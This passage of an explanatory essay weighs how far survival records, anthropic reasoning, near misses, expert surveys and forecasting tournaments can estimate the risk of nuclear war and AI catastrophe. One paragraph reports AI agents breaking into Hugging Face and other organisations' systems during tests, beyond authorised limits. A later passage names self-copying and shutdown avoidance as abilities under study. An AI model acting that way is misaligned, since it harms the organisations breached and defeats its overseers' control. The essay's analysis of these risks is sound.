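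Cotra seems to have been right about the main cause of progress but gave a date she soon abandoned, which is roughly what Yudkowsky's objection would lead us to expect. The comparison still had some value, because in 2020 many people thought human-level AI was too remote to plan for, and the report gave them a specific argument to the contrary. Critics can also complain that it made people too relaxed. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* alleges that Open Philanthropy's forecasts were badly founded and controlled which projects received money, though its author invited readers to refute the charge.

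### The dispute over the outside view

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had already argued about comparisons with past events in 2008, in a long debate on the blog Overcoming Bias. They disagreed about whether a single AI project could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world.

Hanson relied on the history of growth, which he had modelled as a series of exponential periods, each much faster than the one before. Roodman notes that Hanson expected the economy in the next period to double in a matter of days. Because farming and industry had spread through many societies, with no single farm or factory taking over the world, Hanson expected AI to transform the economy as a whole.

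Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works when the new case has the same causes as the old ones. Students can estimate when they will finish an essay from when they finished their last few, because the same person with the same habits is writing all of them. Farming and industry left the human brain as it was, but an AI that could redesign its own mind would be a new kind of cause, so Yudkowsky thought the earlier transitions were a poor guide to it.

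Hanson answered that people can always find some feature that makes their case special, but that if they forecast from a theory of that feature, they are relying on an untested theory. He preferred concepts that had already helped explain past events.

Hanson and Yudkowsky each identified a real weakness in the other's approach. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's standard can dismiss history by describing their subject as unprecedented, and people who promote bad investments often do this. But Hanson's reference class contained only two or three transitions, and he needed a theory to judge that the spread of farming resembles the spread of AI in the relevant way, so he had to argue about causes just as Yudkowsky did.

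Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, proposed in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people stop using the term "outside view" and name the specific method they mean. The term originally meant forecasting from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and psychologists had good evidence that this improves estimates of how long projects will take. People then began to use it for extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging many opinions, correcting for bias, and distrusting anything that sounds strange. The evidence for the original method doesn't automatically support these others, but they all benefit from its reputation.

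Two sources already discussed illustrate his complaint. Roodman calls his accelerating model an outside view and the expectation of steady growth an inside view. Someone who thinks two centuries of steady growth is the natural comparison could easily swap the labels. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander uses "outside view" to mean deferring to the experts and superforecasters, even though they had to choose comparisons of their own. Without the label, readers can ask much more useful questions, such as whether the ancient output figures are accurate or whether the experts know the subject.

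### Principled and convenient comparisons

The simplest safeguard against choosing a comparison because you like its answer is to choose the reference class before working out what it implies. Few people arguing about AI can claim to have done this, since they already know roughly what the hype of the 1960s or the acceleration of growth would suggest. They can still report what other reasonable classes would have suggested. AI Impacts did something similar when it explained that it had picked trends likely to contain jumps, so readers can treat its figure of 32 per cent as a ceiling.

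A good comparison should also rest on a shared cause, and forecasters can check whether that cause is still present. Early AI researchers were too optimistic partly because they thought a program that played excellent chess would have captured the essence of intelligence. A sceptic today could ask whether people are making the same mistake about benchmarks. Evidence can settle that question, so asking it is a much better use of the 1960s than counting the period as one failure and predicting another. If language models that do well on tests also do well at unfamiliar work, the comparison becomes weaker.

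People should also test their rule on cases where they have no stake in the result. For example, someone who dismisses transformative AI because bold predictions about technology usually fail could check what that rule would have implied about aircraft in 1900 or nuclear weapons in 1935, and someone who trusts Roodman's curve could check what a similar curve implied about the size of ships in 1860. Most rules will fail on some of these cases, and how often a rule fails is a better guide to its reliability than the one case that made it seem attractive.

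Finally, forecasters can say in advance what evidence would make them abandon a comparison. The superforecasters who thought 2022 was another false dawn could have named a test score or a level of revenue that AI would be unlikely to reach in a false dawn. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the tournament's organisers asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, they mostly didn't. They may have had good reasons, but without a commitment made beforehand, nobody can tell whether they had tested the comparison.

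## Does humanity's survival so far show that extinction is unlikely?

Our species has survived ice ages, plagues and huge volcanic eruptions, and 81 years have passed since anyone used a nuclear weapon in war. This record limits how large the risks of extinction and nuclear war can have been, but the limit is looser than most people would expect. The record is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that people who warn of extinction, whether from AI or anything else, are exaggerating.

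### What 81 years without nuclear war can prove

Surgeons have the same problem when none of their first hundred patients has died. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised them, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, to divide three by the number of cases to get the upper limit on the risk at 95 per cent confidence. After 100 patients, they can rule out only a risk of death above about 3 per cent.

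The rule comes from asking how high the risk could be before a clean record would be surprising. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* every year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. For 81 years it comes to 3.6 per cent. If the yearly risk had been constant and higher than that, there would have been less than a one in 20 chance of a peace this long.

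| Constant yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 39% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

The long peace is therefore just about compatible with a risk that would make nuclear war within a century almost certain. It is also weak evidence for one lower risk over another. The peace had a 92 per cent chance of happening if the risk is 0.1 per cent a year and a 44 per cent chance if the risk is 1 per cent, so it favours the lower figure by only about two to one. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Nassim Taleb (2008), a former derivatives trader who writes about rare events, suggests that it takes some 3,000 days of data to learn how often something happens if it happens once every 1,000 days. By that standard, we would need about 300 years of data to recognise that a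 war comes once a century.

The 3.6 per cent figure is an upper bound, and a sensible estimate of the risk could be much lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) give an example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Doctors have given 167 patients a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on scans, and none has had a serious reaction. Dividing three by 167 gives a maximum risk of 1.8 per cent, 12 times the known risk of the old agent. But before trying the new agent, doctors would have expected it to be roughly as safe as the old one. Starting from that expectation, Winkler and colleagues estimated the risk at 0.022 per cent.

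Nuclear weapons have no older version with a known risk, so the estimate depends heavily on what people assume before looking at the record. Statisticians have several standard starting points that assume as little as possible, including Laplace's rule, which Davidson adapted to count AI's years of failure. After 81 years without nuclear war, Laplace's rule gives a 1.2 per cent chance of one next year and a 55 per cent chance within a century. The Jeffreys prior, also common, gives 0.6 per cent and 33 per cent. The record can't show which starting point is better.

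### When the risk changes

These figures all rest on the assumption that the risk has been the same every year. It almost certainly hasn't, because the weapons, the number of countries that own them and the relations between those countries have all changed. For example, the risk might have been 5 per cent a year for ten of the 81 years and 0.5 per cent for the other 71.

| Yearly risk since 1945 | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next 100 years if the latest risk continues |
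|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 44% | 63% |
| 5% for ten years, then 0.5% | 42% | 39% |
| 0.5% for 71 years, then 5% | 42% | 99% |

The last two histories are equally likely to produce 81 years of peace, because the order of the dangerous years doesn't change the total risk. But the risk over the next century depends heavily on whether the danger is rising or falling. To tell which, forecasters have to look at its causes, such as how quickly leaders must decide whether to launch.

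The record for advanced AI is much shorter. ChatGPT came out almost four years ago, and four years without a catastrophe rule out only a constant yearly risk above about 53 per cent. Even that overstates what the record shows, because the systems that worry people most don't exist yet.

### How 200,000 years limit the natural risk

Over a long enough period, the same method gives much more impressive results. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to limit the risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of. If the yearly rate is μ, the chance of surviving for *t* years is

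e^(−μ*t*)

The oldest fossils of modern humans are about 200,000 years old, or 315,000 if a more recent discovery in Morocco counts. Our genus, *Homo*, is about two million years old.

| Length of the record | Yearly risk that would make survival a one in ten chance | Yearly risk that would make survival a one in a million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
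| 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore consider it nearly certain that the natural risk is below 1 in 14,000 a year, and likely that it is below 1 in 87,000 a year, which is about 1 in 870 a century. Other evidence fits these limits. Our relative *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every six million years, and there have been 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years. This is good evidence that natural causes are unlikely to drive humanity extinct soon.

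The limit of 1 in 14,000 a year applies only to risks that have stayed the same or declined. If the risk varied, the calculation limits only its average over the whole period, and nuclear weapons have existed for just 0.04 per cent of the 200,000 years. President Kennedy thought the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, Kennedy's odds imply that the risk of extinction that year was more than four times that limit. Kennedy was guessing, and one in a thousand is only an illustration, but the example shows how easily the risk from a new technology could exceed the risk from all natural dangers combined.

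The bound can still help when technology makes a natural danger worse. Someone who claims that a natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year has to explain how modern conditions, such as air travel, made it at least 14 times as dangerous as before. The bound doesn't help with AI, which has no earlier natural risk to multiply. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, predicts that further breakthroughs will allow weapons even more devastating than nuclear bombs, and our ancestors' survival has no bearing on the risk from those weapons either.

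### The turkey's mistake

Taleb illustrates the danger of relying on a good record by describing a turkey that a farmer feeds for 1,000 days. Every meal makes the turkey more confident that people care about its welfare, and on day 1,001 it is killed. Russell (1912) made the same point earlier, in *The Problems of Philosophy*, with a chicken that a man feeds every day until he wrings its neck.

During the 2008 financial crisis, Taleb wrote that a friend had bought a package of risky mortgage loans because "30 years of history show that the trade is safe". By Taleb's account, the banks then lost more than they had ever earned from taking risks.

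The turkey makes two mistakes. First, it overestimates how much surviving 1,000 days proves. A constant daily risk of 0.3 per cent would also fit that record, and would give the turkey about a two in three chance of dying within a year. Second, it assumes that the risk is constant, when the farmer is feeding it in order to kill it. More data would not correct this assumption, because the turkey grows more confident every day until it is killed.

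However, the turkey example does little to show that humanity is in danger. Taleb chose a case in which the good record ends badly, but most things that have happened every day for 1,000 days also happen on the next one. The story is convincing because we know that the farmer plans to kill the turkey. Anyone who compares humanity to the turkey needs evidence of a comparable threat, such as a reason to think that AI systems will become powerful and hard to control. That evidence would support their view without the turkey example, which can't substitute for it.

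Taleb argues that people should demand evidence of safety before they take a large risk, just as nobody needs proof that a gun is loaded before refusing to play Russian roulette. That is sensible advice when people give up little by refusing, but we can't use it to estimate how likely the disaster is.

### Nobody would be left to record an extinction

Another reason to distrust humanity's record is that any species that studies its own history will find that it has never died out, however dangerous its past was. Wars and famines are different because people survive them and can look back on them.

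Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how this might distort estimates of risk. Suppose a disaster had a prior probability *P* of happening in some past period, and that observers like us would exist today with probability *Q* if it did. If it didn't happen, they assume observers would certainly exist. By Bayes's rule, the chance that the disaster happened, given that somebody is here to ask, is

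*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

Suppose a supervolcanic eruption has *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, the eruption happens on 500, and observers survive on 50 of those. There are also observers on the 500 planets where it didn't happen. Of the 550 planets with observers, only 50, or about 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past.

The eruption's real probability was 50 per cent, or 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people who rely on the historical record will systematically underestimate the risk of disasters that could have prevented them from existing. For events that would certainly kill everyone, they say we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

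Ćirković and colleagues think the problem is worst for dangers known mainly from the Earth's own past, such as supervolcanoes. For some other dangers, astronomers can reduce it by looking beyond the Earth, for example at exploding stars in distant galaxies. They also reject a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe. Physicists had pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth for about 4.5 billion years with more energy than any collider could produce, and the planet is still here. But if such a collision could destroy a planet, only people on planets that had been lucky could make this argument.

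### Why the bias may cancel out

Forecasters know roughly which disasters have happened and want to know how likely such disasters are. The formula is correct, but it applies when we already know how likely a disaster was and want to know whether one happened.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the supposed bias disappears once people use all their evidence. Survivors tend to see fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest. But their survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel.

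Suppose each eruption on a planet has a 90% chance of killing everyone. The planet's people have survived 11 periods and find exactly one eruption in the geological record. They want to compare two theories about the chance of an eruption in each period.

| Chance of an eruption in each period | Chance of surviving all 11 periods | Chance of finding exactly one eruption, given survival | Both together |
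|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.14% | 39% | 0.054% |
| 1 in 11 | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9% |

On the third column alone, the higher rate explains the single eruption about four times as well as the lower rate, which is the effect behind the anthropic shadow. But surviving for 11 periods was about 280 times as likely at the lower rate. Together, these two comparisons favour a rate of 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1. Getting one head in 11 flips of a biased coin would give exactly the same odds, so it makes no difference that eruptions can kill the people counting them.

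The algebra shows why. If the chance of an eruption is *p*, the chance of surviving *n* periods with exactly *k* eruptions is proportional to

*p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) × *Q*^*k*

The last factor is the chance that all *k* eruptions spared the observers. It doesn't contain *p*, so it reduces the likelihood of every theory about *p* by the same proportion and gives no evidence for one over another.

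Evidence from survivors can be misleading in other situations. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten people over 100 who follow a Mediterranean diet. The fact that they have all avoided fatal heart attacks is little or no evidence for the diet, because he would have found some centenarians even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would have been good evidence. To work out which case humanity's survival resembles, Thomas imagines a Martian called Jill, who is in no danger from eruptions on Earth and would have noticed if one had killed everybody. She sees that people are still here and infers that deadly eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that people on Earth have the same relevant evidence as Jill and should draw the same conclusion, even though they could never have observed human extinction.

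Some philosophers dispute part of this argument because they think a person's own existence is evidence about how many people there are, which could change the calculation. Thomas accepts that the result depends on which such view one chooses, but thinks it would be odd if people had to settle that dispute before doing ordinary reasoning about chance. For estimating a constant risk, Thomas seems to have the better argument, because the 9 per cent figure leaves out the evidence that survival provides about the rate.

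The dispute makes little difference to the natural extinction bound. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried about the same bias and tested several models of how long humans took to become capable of studying their past. In the simplest model, where this happened by chance in a single step, correcting for the bias raised their limits by less than a factor of two, even in the worst case. If extinction had been very likely, most survivors would have developed science unusually early and would see a short history behind them. The limits fail only if science was almost certain to take close to 200,000 years. Thomas thinks the limits needed no correction.

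Neither side's argument helps when the risk changes over time. Thomas's calculation uses the same value of *p* for every period, and if Jill watched the Earth for 200,000 years, she would learn only about the dangers that existed in that time. She could not tell from centuries of farming what will happen after people build machines more capable than themselves. Thomas says at the outset that we have little evidence about new kinds of catastrophe.

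### What near misses add

Researchers with no disasters to count can try counting near misses. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because somebody had fed a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked other sensors and found nothing. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered the alert.

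A near miss lets forecasters split the risk into two parts:

yearly risk = near misses per year × chance that each one leads to disaster

Suppose there have been eight serious nuclear false alarms since 1945, or about one every ten years. If each had a 10 per cent chance of leading to war, the yearly risk was about 1 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, it was about 0.1 per cent. We have some data on how often false alarms happen, but the chance that one leads to war is even harder to estimate than the yearly risk, because eight false alarms without a war rule out only a chance above about 31 per cent for each.

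People therefore disagree about whether the same incidents show that the world escaped by luck or that safeguards worked as intended. The details of each case are more useful than the number of cases. In 1979, officers could check the warning against independent sensors, which suggests that some safety margin remained. In 1983, a great deal seems to have depended on one man's judgment, although his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. Either incident is a good reason to reject the view that accidental nuclear war is impossible, but it doesn't establish how likely such a war is.

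In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. These cases show that AI systems can act outside their authorised limits and that developers don't always prevent it. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody knows what fraction of such incidents could become catastrophic, and more capable systems may fail in different ways.

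### The record of failed predictions

People who doubt these warnings can point to another long record, of failed predictions of catastrophe. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. There were terrible famines, but none on that scale, and the world's population has more than doubled since. Farmers adopted higher-yielding crops, and governments and markets moved food to where people needed it. If confident, well-informed people have been wrong so often, it is reasonable to ask why the latest warning should be different.

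When a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, that counts more against a confident prediction than against a warning of a small risk. Suppose ten people each predicted a different, independent catastrophe. If each was 90 per cent sure, and those probabilities were right, the chance that none would happen was one in ten billion, so the absence of all ten clearly discredits the predictions. If each had warned of a 5 per cent risk, there was about a 60 per cent chance that none would happen, and the warnings may have been reasonable. Many warnings about AI are of the second kind. A fair count would also include warnings of disasters that did happen, such as pandemics and financial crashes.

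Some predictions fail because people act on them. In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists warned that certain industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed a treaty to phase them out. The prediction failed because of the treaty, so its failure doesn't show that the scientists were wrong to warn people. The case also supports the optimists, because it shows that people can recognise a global danger and deal with it.

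The optimists' strongest argument is that humans have survived by adapting to danger, which they may still be able to do. Their ability to respond may even have improved along with science and medicine. Extinction is also much harder to cause than a terrible disaster. As *Extinction of the human species* points out, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone in every environment where people live, and overcome our ability to learn about the threat and respond to it.

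But people have usually adapted after seeing some of the damage, and they had time to try again when their first response failed. Chemists could measure the ozone layer thinning years before it endangered most people. An optimist could argue that the break-in at Hugging Face was a similar early sign, since people detected it and learned from it, and the damage was limited. That gives some reason for hope if AI's failures become more serious gradually, but much less if a system's first serious failure is irreversible or if AI improves faster than companies and governments can respond.

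## Can anyone give a reliable probability of an AI catastrophe?

Nobody can use humanity's record of survival to calculate the risk from future AI, so researchers have asked people to estimate it directly. Published estimates range from almost zero to 70 per cent. Much of that range comes from real disagreement, but some comes from people answering different questions.

### Estimates of different disasters

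In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and a 2.13 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The median domain expert gave 3 per cent and 12 per cent. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The Black Death might not count as a catastrophe by that definition because, as Astral Codex Ten notes, it killed about a fifth of the world's population over decades.

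Four months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although the institute offered money for persuading others. The format may partly explain this. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning. A reader pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

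In its surveys of AI researchers, AI Impacts asks the broader question of how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no end date and includes futures in which everyone survives but people have permanently lost control. The median answer was 5 per cent in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues and, according to Portfolio, 10 per cent in December 2024.

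The median doubled, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to give round numbers such as 5 or 10 per cent, so a small change in opinion can move the median from one to the other. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question from the 2024 survey, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least 10 per cent, so the median only just reached 10 per cent. The researchers also disagreed widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of the 2023 answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

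Some of the highest figures come from a study that used a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous reasoning and can revise their answers over several rounds. The experts estimated that, without extra precautions, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm over the next five years. The highest estimate was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

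Catastrophic harm in that study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to an intangible such as democracy. A very destructive hurricane can cost $100 billion, so the study's probabilities aren't estimates of the risk of extinction. Saeri and colleagues also caution that the probabilities summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

The Delphi figures look high even for this lower bar when compared with the LEAP panel's answers. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62 per cent chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one in four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16 per cent by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher chance to each of at least two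 of their 24 risks over a similar period, although their threshold for deaths was a million rather than 50. The intangible harms might account for the difference, but so might how the two groups understood the task.

| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Same | By 2100 | 3% |
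| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 2.13% |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Same | By 2100 | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Same | By 2100 | 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Same | No date | 10% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Five years | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |

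Individual researchers have given much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Journalists are more likely to report estimates like these than a guess of 1 per cent, so the published estimates show how worried some insiders are but not what insiders typically think.

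AI systems give more uniform answers. When Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, the median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. But 18 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The models have probably learned the published figures, so someone who asks a chatbot to check the survey may get the survey's own figure back.

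### Why survival would settle so little

If AI hasn't caused extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent will look better than the experts' 3 per cent, but only just. The superforecasters gave that outcome a 99.62 per cent chance and the experts gave it 97 per cent, so it would favour the superforecasters by a factor of

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.027

If someone initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right, humanity's survival would shift the odds only to 50.7 per cent to 49.3 in favour of the lower one. Favouring it by 20 to 1 would require about 112 Earths to face the same danger independently and all survive. If AI did cause extinction, the result would favour the experts' higher estimate by almost eight to one, but fewer than 5,000 people would be left, so probably no one would check the forecasts.

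Very high estimates are easier to test. Survival past a shared deadline would favour an estimate of 0.38 per cent over one of 50 per cent by about two to one. Williams's estimate has a deadline but is also conditional, and a new law could make it impossible to score.

So far, forecasters' accuracy on nearer events hasn't shown whose long-range estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, on the tournament's 38 questions with known answers, the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. The worried and the unworried may still not be equally good judges, because the groups differed so little in accuracy, on so few questions, that a real link could easily have gone unnoticed. Further results in 2030 may reveal a link, but nobody will know then whether it also holds for forecasts about 2100.

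The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that even a very long record of forecasts would do little to show whether a forecaster is reliable about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. If an event has a one in a million chance, that forecaster overstates it by a factor of ten thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with a common logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

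The numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions they get hides the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule. If all the questions were about events with less than a 1 per cent chance, about a thousand would be enough. Organisers could therefore identify people who exaggerate rare risks, although no AI tournament has asked nearly that many questions about rare events. They would still have to show that people who are good at estimating the chance of a dam failure are also good at estimating that of extinction from AI.

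### Paying people to predict each other

Since forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, the tournament also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. The idea is that if everyone works hard on a question, their answers will move towards the truth, so the best way to predict those answers is to look for the truth yourself. In some real-world tests, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

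Rewarding forecasters for matching the others' estimates works less well when there is little evidence to find. A forecaster who has good reason to think the risk is 5 per cent, but knows that most of the others will say 1 per cent, will earn more by saying 1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tournament's published medians make this worse, because later participants can start from them and barely adjust. Estimates might then converge even if no one has learned anything about AI.

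In the tournament, the participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have been less worried because they had better judgment, but the pattern could also arise because people often assume that others think more like them than they really do. Most participants gave low estimates of extinction risk, so someone who gave a high one would tend to overestimate what others would say, whether or not their own estimate was right.

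### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the institute held a more intensive debate between 11 people who were sceptical about the danger and 11 who were concerned, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good. The researchers chose people who strongly disagreed, so these groups can't show what superforecasters or experts in general believe.

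Over eight weeks they read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

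Even that small change had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the gap.

The researchers then asked participants for cruxes, events that people could check by 2030 and that would change their minds. For example, a sceptic who gives a 1 per cent risk might name an event with a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, she will raise her estimate to 3.37 per cent, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 0.41 per cent. These have to average out to her present estimate, and they do:

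0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 1.0

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said they would be more worried if this happened, and the concerned group said they would be less worried if it didn't. But for a typical pair of participants, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030.

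Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the sceptics putting the chance at 90 per cent and the concerned group at 88 per cent. They disagreed mainly about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

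Over a thousand years, the two groups' views were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. So the sceptics were far from certain that AI would turn out well, but they expected any disaster to take much longer.

These differences rested on assumptions that no event before 2030 was likely to change. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinctions of other large animals after humans arrived on most continents. They also trusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

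*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a less flattering explanation for why the earlier tournament changed so few minds. Participants may have been looking for evidence that supported what they already believed, rather than weighing clues about the future methodically. They may have felt freer to search selectively because nobody could soon prove them wrong. In support, Karger and colleagues report that people who were very worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. They also overestimated how worried others were about the long term.

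This pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits a more innocent one. If someone thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable than people, they will naturally give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. The sceptics didn't change their minds either, and they had just as little reason to fear an embarrassing result. The tournament can't show which group was more biased, but it shows that incentives and months of discussion were not enough to produce agreement.

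### The case against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities. They accept that unique events can have probabilities, but argue that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom. In their view, forecasters can justify a probability only with past cases, a theory or their own good judgment, and none of these works for extinction from AI.

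Insurers can estimate a driver's risk because thousands of similar drivers have had accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction from AI. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extending the trend in deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low risk, and that this estimate would apply only to present technology. Narayanan and Kapoor say animal extinctions and industrial accidents are no better as comparisons, because they provide no evidence about whether people will build an AI more capable than themselves or lose control of it.

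Molly Hickman, who works at Metaculus and used to work at the Forecasting Research Institute, replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that forecasts can be useful even without a clear set of past cases. Her best example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put the probability of an invasion before 2023 at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021, 45 per cent in late January 2022 and 70 per cent on 11 February, less than two weeks before Russia invaded, while some well-known publications were telling readers that it would not. However, those forecasters could follow troop movements week by week and look to Russia's earlier invasions of its neighbours, whereas forecasters of extinction from AI have neither kind of evidence.

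Theory can sometimes replace past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of smaller impacts and know roughly how their frequency falls as size increases. Physics also helps them estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. No theory connects AI's abilities to extinction in this way. Forecasts based on the brain's computing power can at most estimate when AI will become powerful, not whether people will control it.

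A causal account can be useful without a probability. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate extinction from collapse and permanent loss of control, and trace the steps that might lead to each. They deliberately don't estimate a probability, and they point out that evidence for one step, such as an AI causing serious harm, doesn't show that the harm would spread or that people would fail to recover. Anyone who wants a probability has to estimate how likely each step is given the ones before it, and those estimates rest mostly on judgment.

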